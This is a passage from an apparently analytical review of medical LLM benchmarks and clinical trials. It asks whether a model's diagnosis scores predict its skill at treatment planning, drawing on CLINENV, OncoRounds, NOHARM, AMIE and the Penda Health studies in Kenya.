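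Sun and colleagues would keep benchmarks but improve them with item response theory, which estimates the chance of a right answer from the question's difficulty and the test-taker's ability. They hope these estimates could eventually guide human oversight, with staff rejecting a model's output where the model will probably fail, accepting it where success is clear, and reviewing only the borderline cases.

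The proposal includes no new experiment, and its predictions would have to be very good to decide which outputs humans can skip reviewing. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies part of the idea in a test that chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. The paper compares the resulting ability estimates with scores on 141 open-ended questions. Those questions also test medical knowledge, so the comparison addresses the effect of the multiple-choice format, not performance with patients.

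Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tasks in the data require, so applying it to a collection of diagnosis benchmarks would not show whether a model can plan treatment.

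## Do models that diagnose well also plan treatment well?

Testing the same models on both tasks can show whether they score lower on treatment than on diagnosis, and whether the models that lead on diagnosis also lead on treatment. Neither result implies the other. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on diagnosis. If they score 50%, 40% and 30% on treatment, each drops 40 points, but a hospital choosing by diagnosis scores would still pick the best planner. If they instead score 70%, 80% and 90% on treatment, the average stays the same, but the hospital would pick the worst planner.

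Most papers emphasize the gap between diagnosis and treatment scores. That gap matters to someone who wants to read 90% on diagnosis as roughly 90% on treatment. But for someone using diagnosis scores to rank models for treatment, all that matters is whether the models fall in the same order on both tasks.

### Hospital admissions, one decision at a time

In *CLINENV*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,509 admissions from the MIMIC-IV hospital records into cases that a model works through in stages. Each management stage stops just before a decision the hospital's doctors made, such as starting a drug or performing a procedure. The model questions four simulated sources (the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and an archive of earlier discharge notes) and then commits to a decision. It receives the doctors' decision before the next stage. In the last stage, it lists the patient's diagnoses.

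One patient, a woman with heart disease, came in with chest pain and fatigue and turned out to be anemic. Her doctors examined her stomach with an endoscope to check for bleeding, started iron tablets, and later prescribed tramadol, an opioid painkiller, for pain in her ribs. A model earns points for proposing the same steps at the same moments.

The team tested seven models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best on both tasks, with an F1 score of 0.51 on diagnosis and 0.17 on management, which here means drugs and procedures together.

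| Model | Diagnosis F1 | Management F1 | Medication score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.511 | 0.172 | 0.097 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.440 | 0.139 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.416 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.383 | 0.126 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.358 | 0.140 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.325 | 0.121 | 0.082 |

Every model scored at least two and a half times as high on diagnosis as on management. Management scores also fell as a hospital stay went on. GPT-5.4 dropped from 0.21 at the first management stage to below 0.03 by the fourth, even though the number of questions it asked per stage rose from about four to more than fifty. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models lack clinical judgment in the later stages, not information. That may be right, but the fourth decision of a hospital stay may also be harder for anyone to predict. For example,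 few doctors reading the anemic woman's record would guess that the next step was tramadol.

### Why this is not purely a gap in ability

The two scores are calculated differently. Lu and colleagues grade a diagnosis by its place in a hierarchy of disease codes. For both the model's diagnosis and the recorded one, they list the code and the broader categories above it, then divide twice the number of shared entries by the total number of entries in the two lists. Suppose "iron-deficiency anemia from blood loss" and "iron-deficiency anemia, cause unknown" have different codes but the same three broader categories. Each list would have four entries, three of them shared, so a model that gave one diagnosis when the record had the other would score 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

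A drug choice can get partial credit too, but only if the model chooses the same type of action as the doctors (start, stop, switch or adjust). The score then depends on how close the two drugs are in an international classification. For the woman with rib pain, starting morphine instead of tramadol would score 0.6, because both are opioids. Raising the dose of the acetaminophen she was already taking would score zero, because that is an adjustment and not a start, although some doctors would try it before an opioid. The dose doesn't affect the score, so even a perfect medication score would leave part of the treatment plan untested.

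The seven models chose the recorded type of action in 53% to 73% of drug decisions. Since 79% of those decisions were to start a drug, a model that always answered "start" would have scored higher than all of them. This suggests that some of the models' errors came from misjudging what kind of decision the doctors were about to make, rather than from not knowing how to treat the patient.

The diagnoses were also easier to get right because the most common ones were long-standing conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, acid reflux and diabetes. In the last stage, a model can ask the patient about past illnesses and the nurse about current drugs, and a patient who takes metformin very probably has diabetes. The record contains no such clue to a management decision, because that decision hasn't been made yet when the model has to propose it.

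Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable alternative may count as a miss. They add that this doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same cases, but it could if one model's choices were closer to those of the single American medical center that supplied the records. Scores from doctors who had never treated these patients would help to show how low 0.17 is. Even for diagnosis, the clinician who took the EarlyDx test scored only 0.31.

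### How the gap changes with the scoring

An older benchmark shows an even larger gap. In *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested five models on MedR-Bench, a set of cases drawn from published case reports. DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, named the right disease in 89.8% of cases when it had all the test results. Only 30.5% of its treatment plans counted as correct, even though the question included the diagnosis.

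These percentages come from different patients, 957 for diagnosis and 496 for treatment, and from different grading methods. For diagnosis, an LLM checked whether the model's answer meant the same as the published one. Because one disease can have several good treatments, the LLM graded treatment plans using web search results as well as the published plan. The gap also depends on which diagnosis score one uses. DeepSeek-R1's diagnostic accuracy was 71.8% when it had only one chance to request test results, and using that score would shrink the gap from 59 points to 41.

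In the same study, more than 95% of the reasoning steps behind the treatment plans were factually correct for most of the models, which suggests that many of the rejected plans were not foolish. Some may have been sensible alternatives to the plan in the case report, although a plan can rest on true statements and still be wrong for the patient.

*Beyond English Benchmarks* (Souza, Melo and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on Brazilian case reports in Portuguese and English, and found higher scores for treatment (0.78 to 0.84) than for diagnostic accuracy (0.40 to 0.64). One reason is that the model was given the correct diagnosis before it wrote a treatment plan, so a wrong diagnosis couldn't affect the plan. This design therefore comes close to measuring only P(T | D) in the formula for the share of acceptable plans.

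The treatment scale was also more generous. Three LLM judges rated each plan from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the team divided the average by 5, so the worst possible plan scored 0.2, not 0. If the worst plan is rescaled to 0, the scores range from about 0.73 to 0.80, which is still higher than for diagnosis. Clear writing accounts for a third of the score, and all four models wrote clearly. On accuracy alone, the average ratings were about 0.72 to 0.77. These ratings don't measure the share of plans that a doctor would accept, so they don't show that the models plan treatment better than they diagnose.

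The gap between diagnosis and treatment scores is small when the cases are the same and the scoring is similar. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on OncoRounds, a set of 20 invented but realistic cases, nearly all blood cancers. Each case has three rounds, from the first visit to the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, the model requests information one item at a time and then gives a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. The models averaged 66.6% on diagnosis and 58.8% on treatment. Partly correct answers earned half credit on both.

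Even here, 58.8% is a score based on points, not the share of cases in which the models chose the right treatment. For each item in the reference plan, a model could earn one point for the action, one for stating its purpose (therapeutic, diagnostic or supportive) and one for its priority. Braitsch and colleagues write that every model scored higher on diagnosis than on treatment, but in their published results five of the 32 scored higher on treatment.

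| Benchmark | Same cases for both tasks? | Diagnosis given before treatment? | Diagnosis | Treatment or management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINENV | Yes | No | 0.51 (GPT-5.4) | 0.17 (GPT-5.4) |
| MedR-Bench | No | Yes | 89.8% (DeepSeek-R1) | 30.5% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| OncoRounds | Yes | No | 66.6% (average) | 58.8% (average) |
| Brazilian case reports | Partly | Yes | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.78 to 0.84 |

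The gap between the two columns can't be read as a difference in skill, because the models, patients and scoring rules differ between rows, and within most rows the two scores measure different things. The fairest comparison is in OncoRounds, where the scores differ by about eight points.

### A larger gap that is not about treatment

In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but met all the criteria together in only 29.4%. This gap alone does not show that the best models can diagnose but not treat.

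KlinikeBench has 333 cases written by clinicians. In each case, a model talks with a simulated patient and uses software tools, for example to order a blood test, refer the patient or prescribe a drug. To pass, it must name the right disease, ask about every topic on a hidden list, use every required tool and follow any restrictions on tool use. A prescription may be one of the required actions, but the check for required tools only tests whether the tool's name appears in the record of the visit, not whether the plan as a whole is good.

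A score that requires everything to be right will also be lower than a score for one part. The typical case requires five tools. If a model used each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would use all five in 0.85⁵ = 44% of cases. Claude Opus 5 used all the required tools in 44.1% of cases, so its low combined score is compatible with getting most individual steps right.

Some models may also have run out of steps. On a subset of 50 cases, Fang and colleagues raised the step limit to 45. The share of cases in which xAI's Grok 4.7 used all the required tools rose from 46% to 80%, while its diagnostic accuracy stayed at 78%. Other models gained much less, and removing the limit altogether raised Grok's share only to 66%. Still, the gap between Grok's diagnostic accuracy and its tool use is partly a result of the test's design, since it depends so heavily on the step limit.

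### Do the same models lead on both tasks?

Across the seven models in CLINENV, diagnosis scores have a correlation of about 0.76 with management scores and about 0.36 with medication scores. We calculated these correlations from the published scores. With only seven models, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, from 0.02 to 0.96 for management and from −0.54 to 0.88 for medication. The management correlation also depends heavily on GPT-5.4, which is far ahead on both tasks. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.51.

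Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, came second to last on diagnosis and first on medication. But all seven medication scores lie between 0.07 and 0.10, so small errors could reorder them. Scores this low and close together are weak evidence about which model chooses drugs best, and so about whether it is a mistake to choose a model by its diagnosis score.

OncoRounds gives a better estimate because it tests 32 models on the same cases for both tasks. We calculate a correlation of 0.64 between diagnosis and treatment scores, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.81. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve and two of these models are picked at random, the one with the higher diagnosis score would also have the higher treatment score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

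However, a hospital would probably compare only models that diagnose well rather than pick at random. Among the 16 models with the highest diagnosis scores, the correlation drops to 0.47, with an interval that just includes zero, and the chance of picking the better planner drops to about 65%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best diagnosis score and tied for fourth on treatment, so choosing it would have worked out well. GPT-5 Mini had the best treatment score but ranked 20th on diagnosis.

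GPT-5 Mini's lead is suspicious, though, because Braitsch and colleagues used five copies of GPT-5 Mini as the judge, and a model may favor answers that resemble its own. The judge agreed well with a hematologist overall, but that doesn't rule out this bias. Excluding GPT-5 Mini raises the correlation across the other 31 models to 0.69.

With only 20 cases, each model's scores depend partly on luck, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Many of the 32 models are also closely related, such as the five Claude models, so they provide less evidence than 32 unrelated models would, and the interval should probably be wider.

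Part of the correlation may also come from skill at requesting test results, which many diagnosis benchmarks don't test. In OncoRounds, a model that requests few results has less information for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The share of available information that a model obtained correlated 0.69 with its overall accuracy. In the last round, the models obtained only 26% of the available information and often missed the genetic results that determine which treatment suits the patient. A benchmark that supplies the full case description doesn't test whether models request the results they need, so its scores might have a correlation below 0.64 with treatment scores in OncoRounds.

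The smaller studies had mixed results. On the Brazilian case reports, the four models ranked in the same order for diagnosis and treatment in both languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini first and Google's MedGemma last. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match by chance one time in 24. In Portuguese, though, the top two treatment scores were nearly tied, at 0.837 and 0.836.

In MedR-Bench, the model that scored highest on treatment was Baichuan-M1, a medical model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). DeepSeek-R1, which led on diagnosis, has 671 billion. Baichuan-M1's lead on treatment was only about one case out of 496, but it is surprising that such a small model kept up. On rare diseases, 30.3% of its plans were judged correct, almost as high as on the full set, while DeepSeek-R1 fell to 27.3%. Qiu and colleagues credit Baichuan-M1's extra medical training.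 If they are right, training can improve treatment planning without giving a model the best diagnosis score.

The trial by Bean and colleagues is a similar exception, since the model best at naming conditions was the worst at choosing a level of care. But the trial tested only three models, too few to establish a pattern.

Across the 31 models in KlinikeBench, we calculate a correlation of 0.53 (interval 0.21 to 0.74) between diagnostic accuracy and the share of cases in which a model used all the required tools. This interval is probably too narrow as well, because 21 of the models come from OpenAI or Anthropic. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly but used all the required tools in only 8.7%. It would rank above GPT-5.4 on diagnosis alone, although GPT-5.4 used all the required tools in 53.2% of cases.

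These results support using diagnosis scores to rule out weak models, but the scores help much less in choosing among strong ones. The revised NOHARM results showed the same pattern for knowledge tests.

### When one score improves, does the other?

A correlation across models doesn't show how a single model's treatment planning changes when it gets better at diagnosis. Developers need to know this when they release a new version and report only its diagnosis score.

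The Brazilian study provides a natural experiment because each model handled the same cases in Portuguese and English. Diagnostic accuracy was 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points higher in English, while treatment scores were 1.3 to 2.7 points lower. Souza and colleagues attribute the lower treatment scores to the judges rather than the models, since the difference largely disappeared in other judges' ratings. Even so, none of the four models improved in treatment despite a substantial gain in diagnosis.

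English could still make a difference in a clinic. The models already had the diagnosis when they wrote their plans, so fewer wrong diagnoses could not lead to better plans in this test. If the models had to diagnose the patients first, some of the gain would probably carry over to the plans. The experiment shows only that something that helps a model name a disease won't necessarily help it choose a treatment once it has the diagnosis.

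Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two stages. They first trained it on examples of successful visits. Its diagnostic accuracy on 50 unseen cases rose from 26% to 39%, and the share of cases in which it used every required tool rose from 3% to 33%. They then trained it further with a reward that depended only on the diagnosis. Accuracy rose to 44%, while the share of cases in which it used every required tool was 32%. The changes in the second stage are too small to be certain with 50 cases, but they are what one would expect if a model improves mainly at what its training rewards.

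### A general ability behind many scores

Krakauer and others found a single factor behind many benchmark scores. If that factor reflects a general ability, it would explain why diagnosis and treatment scores tend to rise together. It would also limit how much a diagnosis score can add to what other benchmark scores already show.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites a study of 591 models in which Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in benchmark scores. Kearns also analyzed open models' scores from a public leaderboard on 19 language and reasoning tasks, none of them medical. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of model size, so larger models' advantage on nearly every task explains only part of the correlation.

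Correlations between individual pairs of tasks vary widely around the average. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that both involve looking up the properties of listed objects, but 0.11 between a task about sports and a puzzle about who is lying. Diagnosis and treatment planning share medical knowledge, so they probably correlate more strongly than the sports and lying tasks, but these general results can't show how strongly.

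It is also unclear whether the tasks share one main factor. In a standard analysis, Kearns found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common, and he suspected that it mostly reflected model size. When he included size in the analysis and allowed for scores that level off near the top and bottom of the scale, he instead found two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. But he found almost the same two factors when he allowed for the leveling off and left out size. The single factor may therefore have come partly from assuming that scores rise in a straight line with ability.

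Across the 32 models, we calculated a correlation of 0.64 between diagnosis and treatment scores on OncoRounds. General ability alone could produce this correlation. If diagnosis and treatment scores each had a correlation of 0.8 with general ability and had nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Nobody has measured the two values of 0.8, so this doesn't prove that general ability explains the whole correlation. But the correlation by itself is not evidence of a special connection between diagnosing and treating.

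If general ability were the whole explanation, a good test of mathematics or coding would rank models for treatment planning as well as a diagnosis benchmark would. The diagnosis benchmark would also be of little use for comparing models with similar general ability, which is where hospitals most need help choosing.

An evaluator can check this by giving the same models a general test, a diagnosis test and a treatment test. If *d*, *t* and *g* stand for the three scores and *r* for the correlation between two of them, the correlation between diagnosis and treatment among models of equal general ability is

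(*r*<sub>dt</sub> − *r*<sub>dg</sub> × *r*<sub>tg</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>dg</sub>²) × (1 − *r*<sub>tg</sub>²))

With the numbers above, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.64, so the result is zero. If diagnosis and treatment scores instead had a correlation of 0.80, the result would be 0.16 / 0.36 = 0.44, and a diagnosis score would help predict treatment performance beyond what a general test predicts. The treatment test would have to give credit for every acceptable plan. Otherwise it would measure how well models guess what one team of doctors did, as CLINENV partly does.

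## How can treatment planning be tested directly?

To test treatment planning directly, an evaluator can ask a model for treatment plans and grade them. The main difficulty is deciding which plans count as correct. In the kidney infection case, for example, two doctors preferred different antibiotics and both choices were sound. The parts of a plan can also differ in quality. A model might choose a good drug but get the dose slightly wrong and leave out a follow-up blood test, and someone has to decide how much each mistake matters.

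### Four sources of reference answers

Evaluators can compare a model's plan with what the patient's own doctors did, with clinical guidelines, or with the judgment of an expert panel. They can also look at what happens to patients.

| Source | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded care | The model would have done what one team did | Whether another plan was as good, or the team made a mistake |
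| Guidelines | The plan follows published advice for patients with this disease | Whether the advice suits this patient |
| Expert panel | Experienced doctors find the plan acceptable | Whether patients would do well on it |
| Patient outcomes | Patients do better when clinicians use the model | Which part of the care made the difference |

Recorded care takes little work to collect because hospitals already have the records. But benchmarks that use it, such as CLINENV, give sound alternatives lower scores and reward a model for repeating the doctors' mistakes.

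Guidelines give evaluators a public standard they can update, but they don't settle every case. Liévin and colleagues point out that guidelines often don't apply to individual practice settings and that experienced clinicians depart from them more often than novices do. A test that rewarded only agreement with guidelines could therefore score an expert lower than a novice.

An expert panel can accept several plans and consider the particular patient, but its members have to agree, which is easier on simple questions. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked physicians three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. The majority vote of three physicians was the reference answer, and physicians matched it 90.5% of the time. Some of that agreement may be automatic, because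 when three people vote yes or no, at least two are always in the majority. The questions also don't cover more detailed treatment decisions, such as which drug to prescribe.

Patient outcomes are closest to what a hospital director cares about, but a fixed benchmark can't use them. A patient's record shows what happened after the treatment the patient received, not what would have happened after the one the model proposed. To measure outcomes, evaluators have to run a study in which the model influences real care. They need many patients because good decisions sometimes lead to bad outcomes.

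### Two trials of doctors with GPT-4

Two randomized trials show how expert panels work in practice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to solve up to six diagnostic cases. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), 92 doctors had an hour for up to five management cases. In both trials, all the doctors had their usual resources, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the cases alone.

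| | Diagnosis trial | Management trial |
|---|---|---|
| Score of doctors with GPT-4 | 76% (median) | 43.0% (mean) |
| Score of doctors without GPT-4 | 74% (median) | 35.7% (mean) |
| Estimated effect of access to GPT-4 | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Score of GPT-4 alone | 92% (median) | 43.7% (mean) |
| GPT-4 alone compared with doctors without it | +16 points (2 to 30) | +7.3 points (−0.7 to 15.4) |
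| Effect of access on time per case | −82 seconds (−195 to 31) | +119 seconds (17 to 221) |

The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals. The estimated effects allow for differences between doctors and between cases, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the raw scores.

In the diagnosis trial, doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than they did. Goh and colleagues consider prompting as one possible explanation, since they had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the doctors had to work out what to ask on their own.

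The management cases came from a podcast series about decisions with no clear right answer. Doctors received the information in stages and couldn't change earlier answers. For each case, Goh and colleagues convened a panel of one team member, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field. The panel refined a scoring rubric over several rounds. The rubric gave points for every answer the panel considered reasonable, up to a maximum for each question, so two doctors could choose different next steps and both earn points.

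A score of 43% on such a rubric doesn't mean most of the plans were bad, because the full total includes many reasonable answers and a doctor can treat a patient well without giving all of them. The team set no passing mark, so the scores show which group gave fuller answers but not whether either group's plans were good enough for a patient.

The rubric also took no points away for wrong answers, so a doctor who recommended a suitable drug and a dangerous one scored the same as a doctor who recommended only the suitable one. This could favor long answers, which LLMs tend to produce. When the team adjusted for response length, the benefit of GPT-4 shrank from 6.5 to 3.7 points, but the interval (0.7 to 6.7) still excluded zero. In a separate analysis, raters judged that about 7.7% of the answers from doctors with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of the answers from doctors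 without it. GPT-4 therefore doesn't seem to have made the advice more dangerous, though the trial was small for detecting such a difference.

The two trials don't test whether GPT-4 helps doctors with management but not with diagnosis. They used different doctors, cases and scoring rules, and their estimated effects differ by only 4.5 points, with an interval that we calculate as about −3 to 12.

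The management trial also contains evidence against that conclusion, because some of its questions were about diagnosis. On those, doctors with GPT-4 scored 12.1 points higher than doctors without it (3.1 to 21.0), compared with 6.1 points higher on the management questions (2.5 to 9.7). The intervals overlap, and fewer of the cases included diagnostic questions, but both results come from the same doctors.

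GPT-4 is long out of date, so neither trial shows how much a current model would help. The management rubric remains useful because it shows that a panel can give credit for several acceptable answers and still grade consistently. The graders agreed on 82% of the scored cases.

### Guidelines and repeat visits

A single vignette can't show whether a model changes its plan when a treatment fails. To test this in their study of AMIE, Liévin and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios, each with three visits spread over weeks or months of simulated time. The later visits added new symptoms, responses to treatment, or test results.

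The scenarios cover five specialties and follow guidance from BMJ Best Practice and the United Kingdom's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. An actor played each patient in a text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care doctors, in random order. After every visit, AMIE and the doctor each submitted a plan. Three specialists rated each plan without knowing who had written it, and the median of their ratings was the plan's score.

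One part of AMIE talks to the patient, and the other searches a collection of guidelines, drafts four plans and merges them into a final plan with citations. The doctors could consult the same guidelines. The table shows the percentage of cases rated favorably, with AMIE first and the doctors second.

| Rating | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95 vs. 72 | 96 vs. 80 | 98 vs. 81 |
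| Treatments appropriate | 87 vs. 66 | 90 vs. 62 | 94 vs. 71 |
| Treatments precise enough | 96 vs. 62 | 95 vs. 65 | 95 vs. 67 |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 91 vs. 87 | 93 vs. 75 | 97 vs. 79 |

AMIE did significantly better on all of these. There was no significant difference on other ratings, such as avoiding unnecessary tests at the third visit (88% for AMIE and 90% for the doctors). AMIE's ratings did not fall as the cases went on, whereas the models in CLINENV did much worse at later decisions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because specialists judged AMIE's plans on their merits, not against recorded care.

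The design favors AMIE in some ways. The team built the scenarios to have definitive answers and based them on guidelines, which AMIE can search quickly. The doctors worked in Canada and India and may not have known the British guidance well. They also had to type their plans as free text. In a real clinic, ordering software often fills in standard doses and pharmacists check prescriptions, so a doctor who writes only "start an antibiotic" in a study might still order the right dose at work. The visits were actually only one or two days apart, though, which probably made it easier for the doctors to remember each patient.

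Liévin and colleagues also introduced a rating scale for ten aspects of management reasoning, including how well a doctor monitors and adjusts the plan. In about half of the comparisons between AMIE and doctors, neither did better, and most of the rest favored AMIE. The team calls the scale a first step and says its reliability in real practice still has to be shown.

A third measure in the study, RxQA, tests knowledge of medication with 600 multiple-choice questions drawn from American and British drug references and checked by pharmacists. On the harder questions, AMIE got 50.6% right without references and 57.9% with them, compared with 41.5% and 47.8% for the doctors. On the easier questions, AMIE got 73.8% right with references and the doctors 67.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

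Specialists usually approved of AMIE's treatment plans, but AMIE missed many questions about drugs, even with reference material. RxQA is harder than everyday prescribing because the team chose questions that Google's Gemini model could not answer without the drug's label. Still, the results show that treatment involves more than one skill, so a single score can't measure it. A test of drug facts might catch an error about a rare interaction that specialists overlook in a plan, but only a test of whole plans shows whether a model would stop an ineffective drug at the right time.

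### Rating every action for benefit and harm

Treatment questions often have no single right answer, so the NOHARM benchmark has physicians rate individual actions instead of whole plans. Its 100 requests for specialist advice came from Stanford Health Care. Eight LLMs suggested good and bad actions for each request, and physicians merged the duplicates. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each remaining action from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

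A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher on the scale, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain. An error is more serious the closer the action's rating is to either end of the scale, but it counts as severe only if all three physicians labeled it severe. The physicians could also mark two actions as equivalent, such as two antibiotics that would work equally well.

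The benchmark counts physicians as agreeing on an action when all three ratings fall within three neighboring points on the scale. They agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions by this definition, so breaking a plan into actions seems to remove much of the disagreement that makes whole plans hard to grade.

In the 2026 version, the main score is an F1 score that weights mild, moderate and severe items at 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a patient has a urinary infection, and the experts want an antibiotic (weight 24), a urine culture (8) and advice on when to come back (1), but consider a scan inappropriate (1).

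| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Antibiotic, advice, scan | Culture, advice, scan |
| Leaves out | Culture | Antibiotic |
| Weighted share of wanted actions included | 25/33 = 0.76 | 9/33 = 0.27 |
| Weighted share of recommended actions that are appropriate | 25/26 = 0.96 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| F1 score | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Both plans miss one useful action and add a useless one, but the second plan scores half as much because it leaves the infection untreated. A model that recommends the right drug at a different dose gets half credit for that action.

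The 2026 version reports results for 20 general LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have been more harmful than following any of the LLMs' advice.

These figures also aren't rates of harm in real clinics. A doctor who asks a model for advice can fill in what it leaves out, and many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which the doctor might have arranged anyway. The LLM that grades the answers also often counts an action as missing when an answer only implies it. However, the models' ranking stayed broadly the same when the NOHARM team left out whole categories of action, such as counseling or referral.

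*IatroBench* (2026) also scores harm from omissions and from bad recommendations separately, and found more from omissions in all six models it tested. The Opus model that did the scoring also caused the least harm from omissions, so the ranking needs checking with another judge.

The five older models tested by Gourabathina and colleagues made the opposite mistake, generally recommending unnecessary visits and tests more often than physicians did. A model can make both mistakes with one patient, for example by sending someone with a harmless rash to a clinic without mentioning the warning signs that would make a visit urgent. A treatment test therefore needs to count both omissions and bad recommendations. Otherwise, a model could score well by recommending everything or by saying little.

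Gourabathina and colleagues also found that models' advice depended on how the patient wrote. When they made the patients' descriptions more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten points. Some of the rewriting may have changed the medical content, so the team repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over all the kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and two other models lost 13 or more. Treatment tests with one neatly written description per patient would miss this weakness.

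Multiple-choice tests are poorly suited to finding omissions because the right action is already among the answer options. This may be one reason MedQA scores did not significantly predict the completeness of models' advice in the first version of NOHARM.

The NOHARM team also ran a randomized study in April 2026 that updates the management trial by Goh and colleagues. In it, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' scores, this time on a rubric that penalized harmful actions. But the doctors often left out good advice from the model. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's.

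### Studies in live care

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, notes that most comparisons of AI systems with doctors rely on simulated vignettes and don't establish safety or effectiveness with real patients. Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, measured both diagnosis and treatment in real patient care. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have completed three years of training and a one-year internship.

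Both studies tested AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record while the clinician fills it in. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice. The studies therefore measure how well clinicians do with the tool, not how well GPT-4o would plan treatment alone.

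*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had used it, then rated the records of 5,666 visits from 1 to 5, with separate scores for diagnosis and treatment. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

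Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. In absolute terms, however, the reduction was larger for treatment. The tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits and one diagnostic error in every 18.1. From these figures, we estimate that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 55%.

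Treatment errors were considerably more common than diagnostic errors, even though the same physicians rated both in the same patients. Part of the difference is probably because the treatment category covered drugs, procedures, referrals, patient education and follow-up, which gave clinicians more ways to go wrong. Still, someone who knew only the diagnostic error rate would have badly underestimated how often these clinicians made treatment errors.

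The raters saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more complete notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. A benchmark whose only judge is an LLM could exaggerate a benefit in the same way.

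In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial at Penda with patient outcomes as the main measure (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

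Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably changed the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. The trial makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small benefit.

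Expert ratings of 2,000 visits gave a much clearer result. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool (1.28 to 2.36), and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). Correct use of antibiotics for fever and incorrect use of malaria drugs did not differ significantly, but few patients were eligible for these comparisons.

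Better-rated plans may not lead to measurably better outcomes, for several reasons. Most primary care patients recover whichever of several reasonable treatments they get. Some benefits, such as those of treating high blood pressure, take far longer than 14 days to appear. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. An expert panel judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them. The notes may also have improved more than the care.

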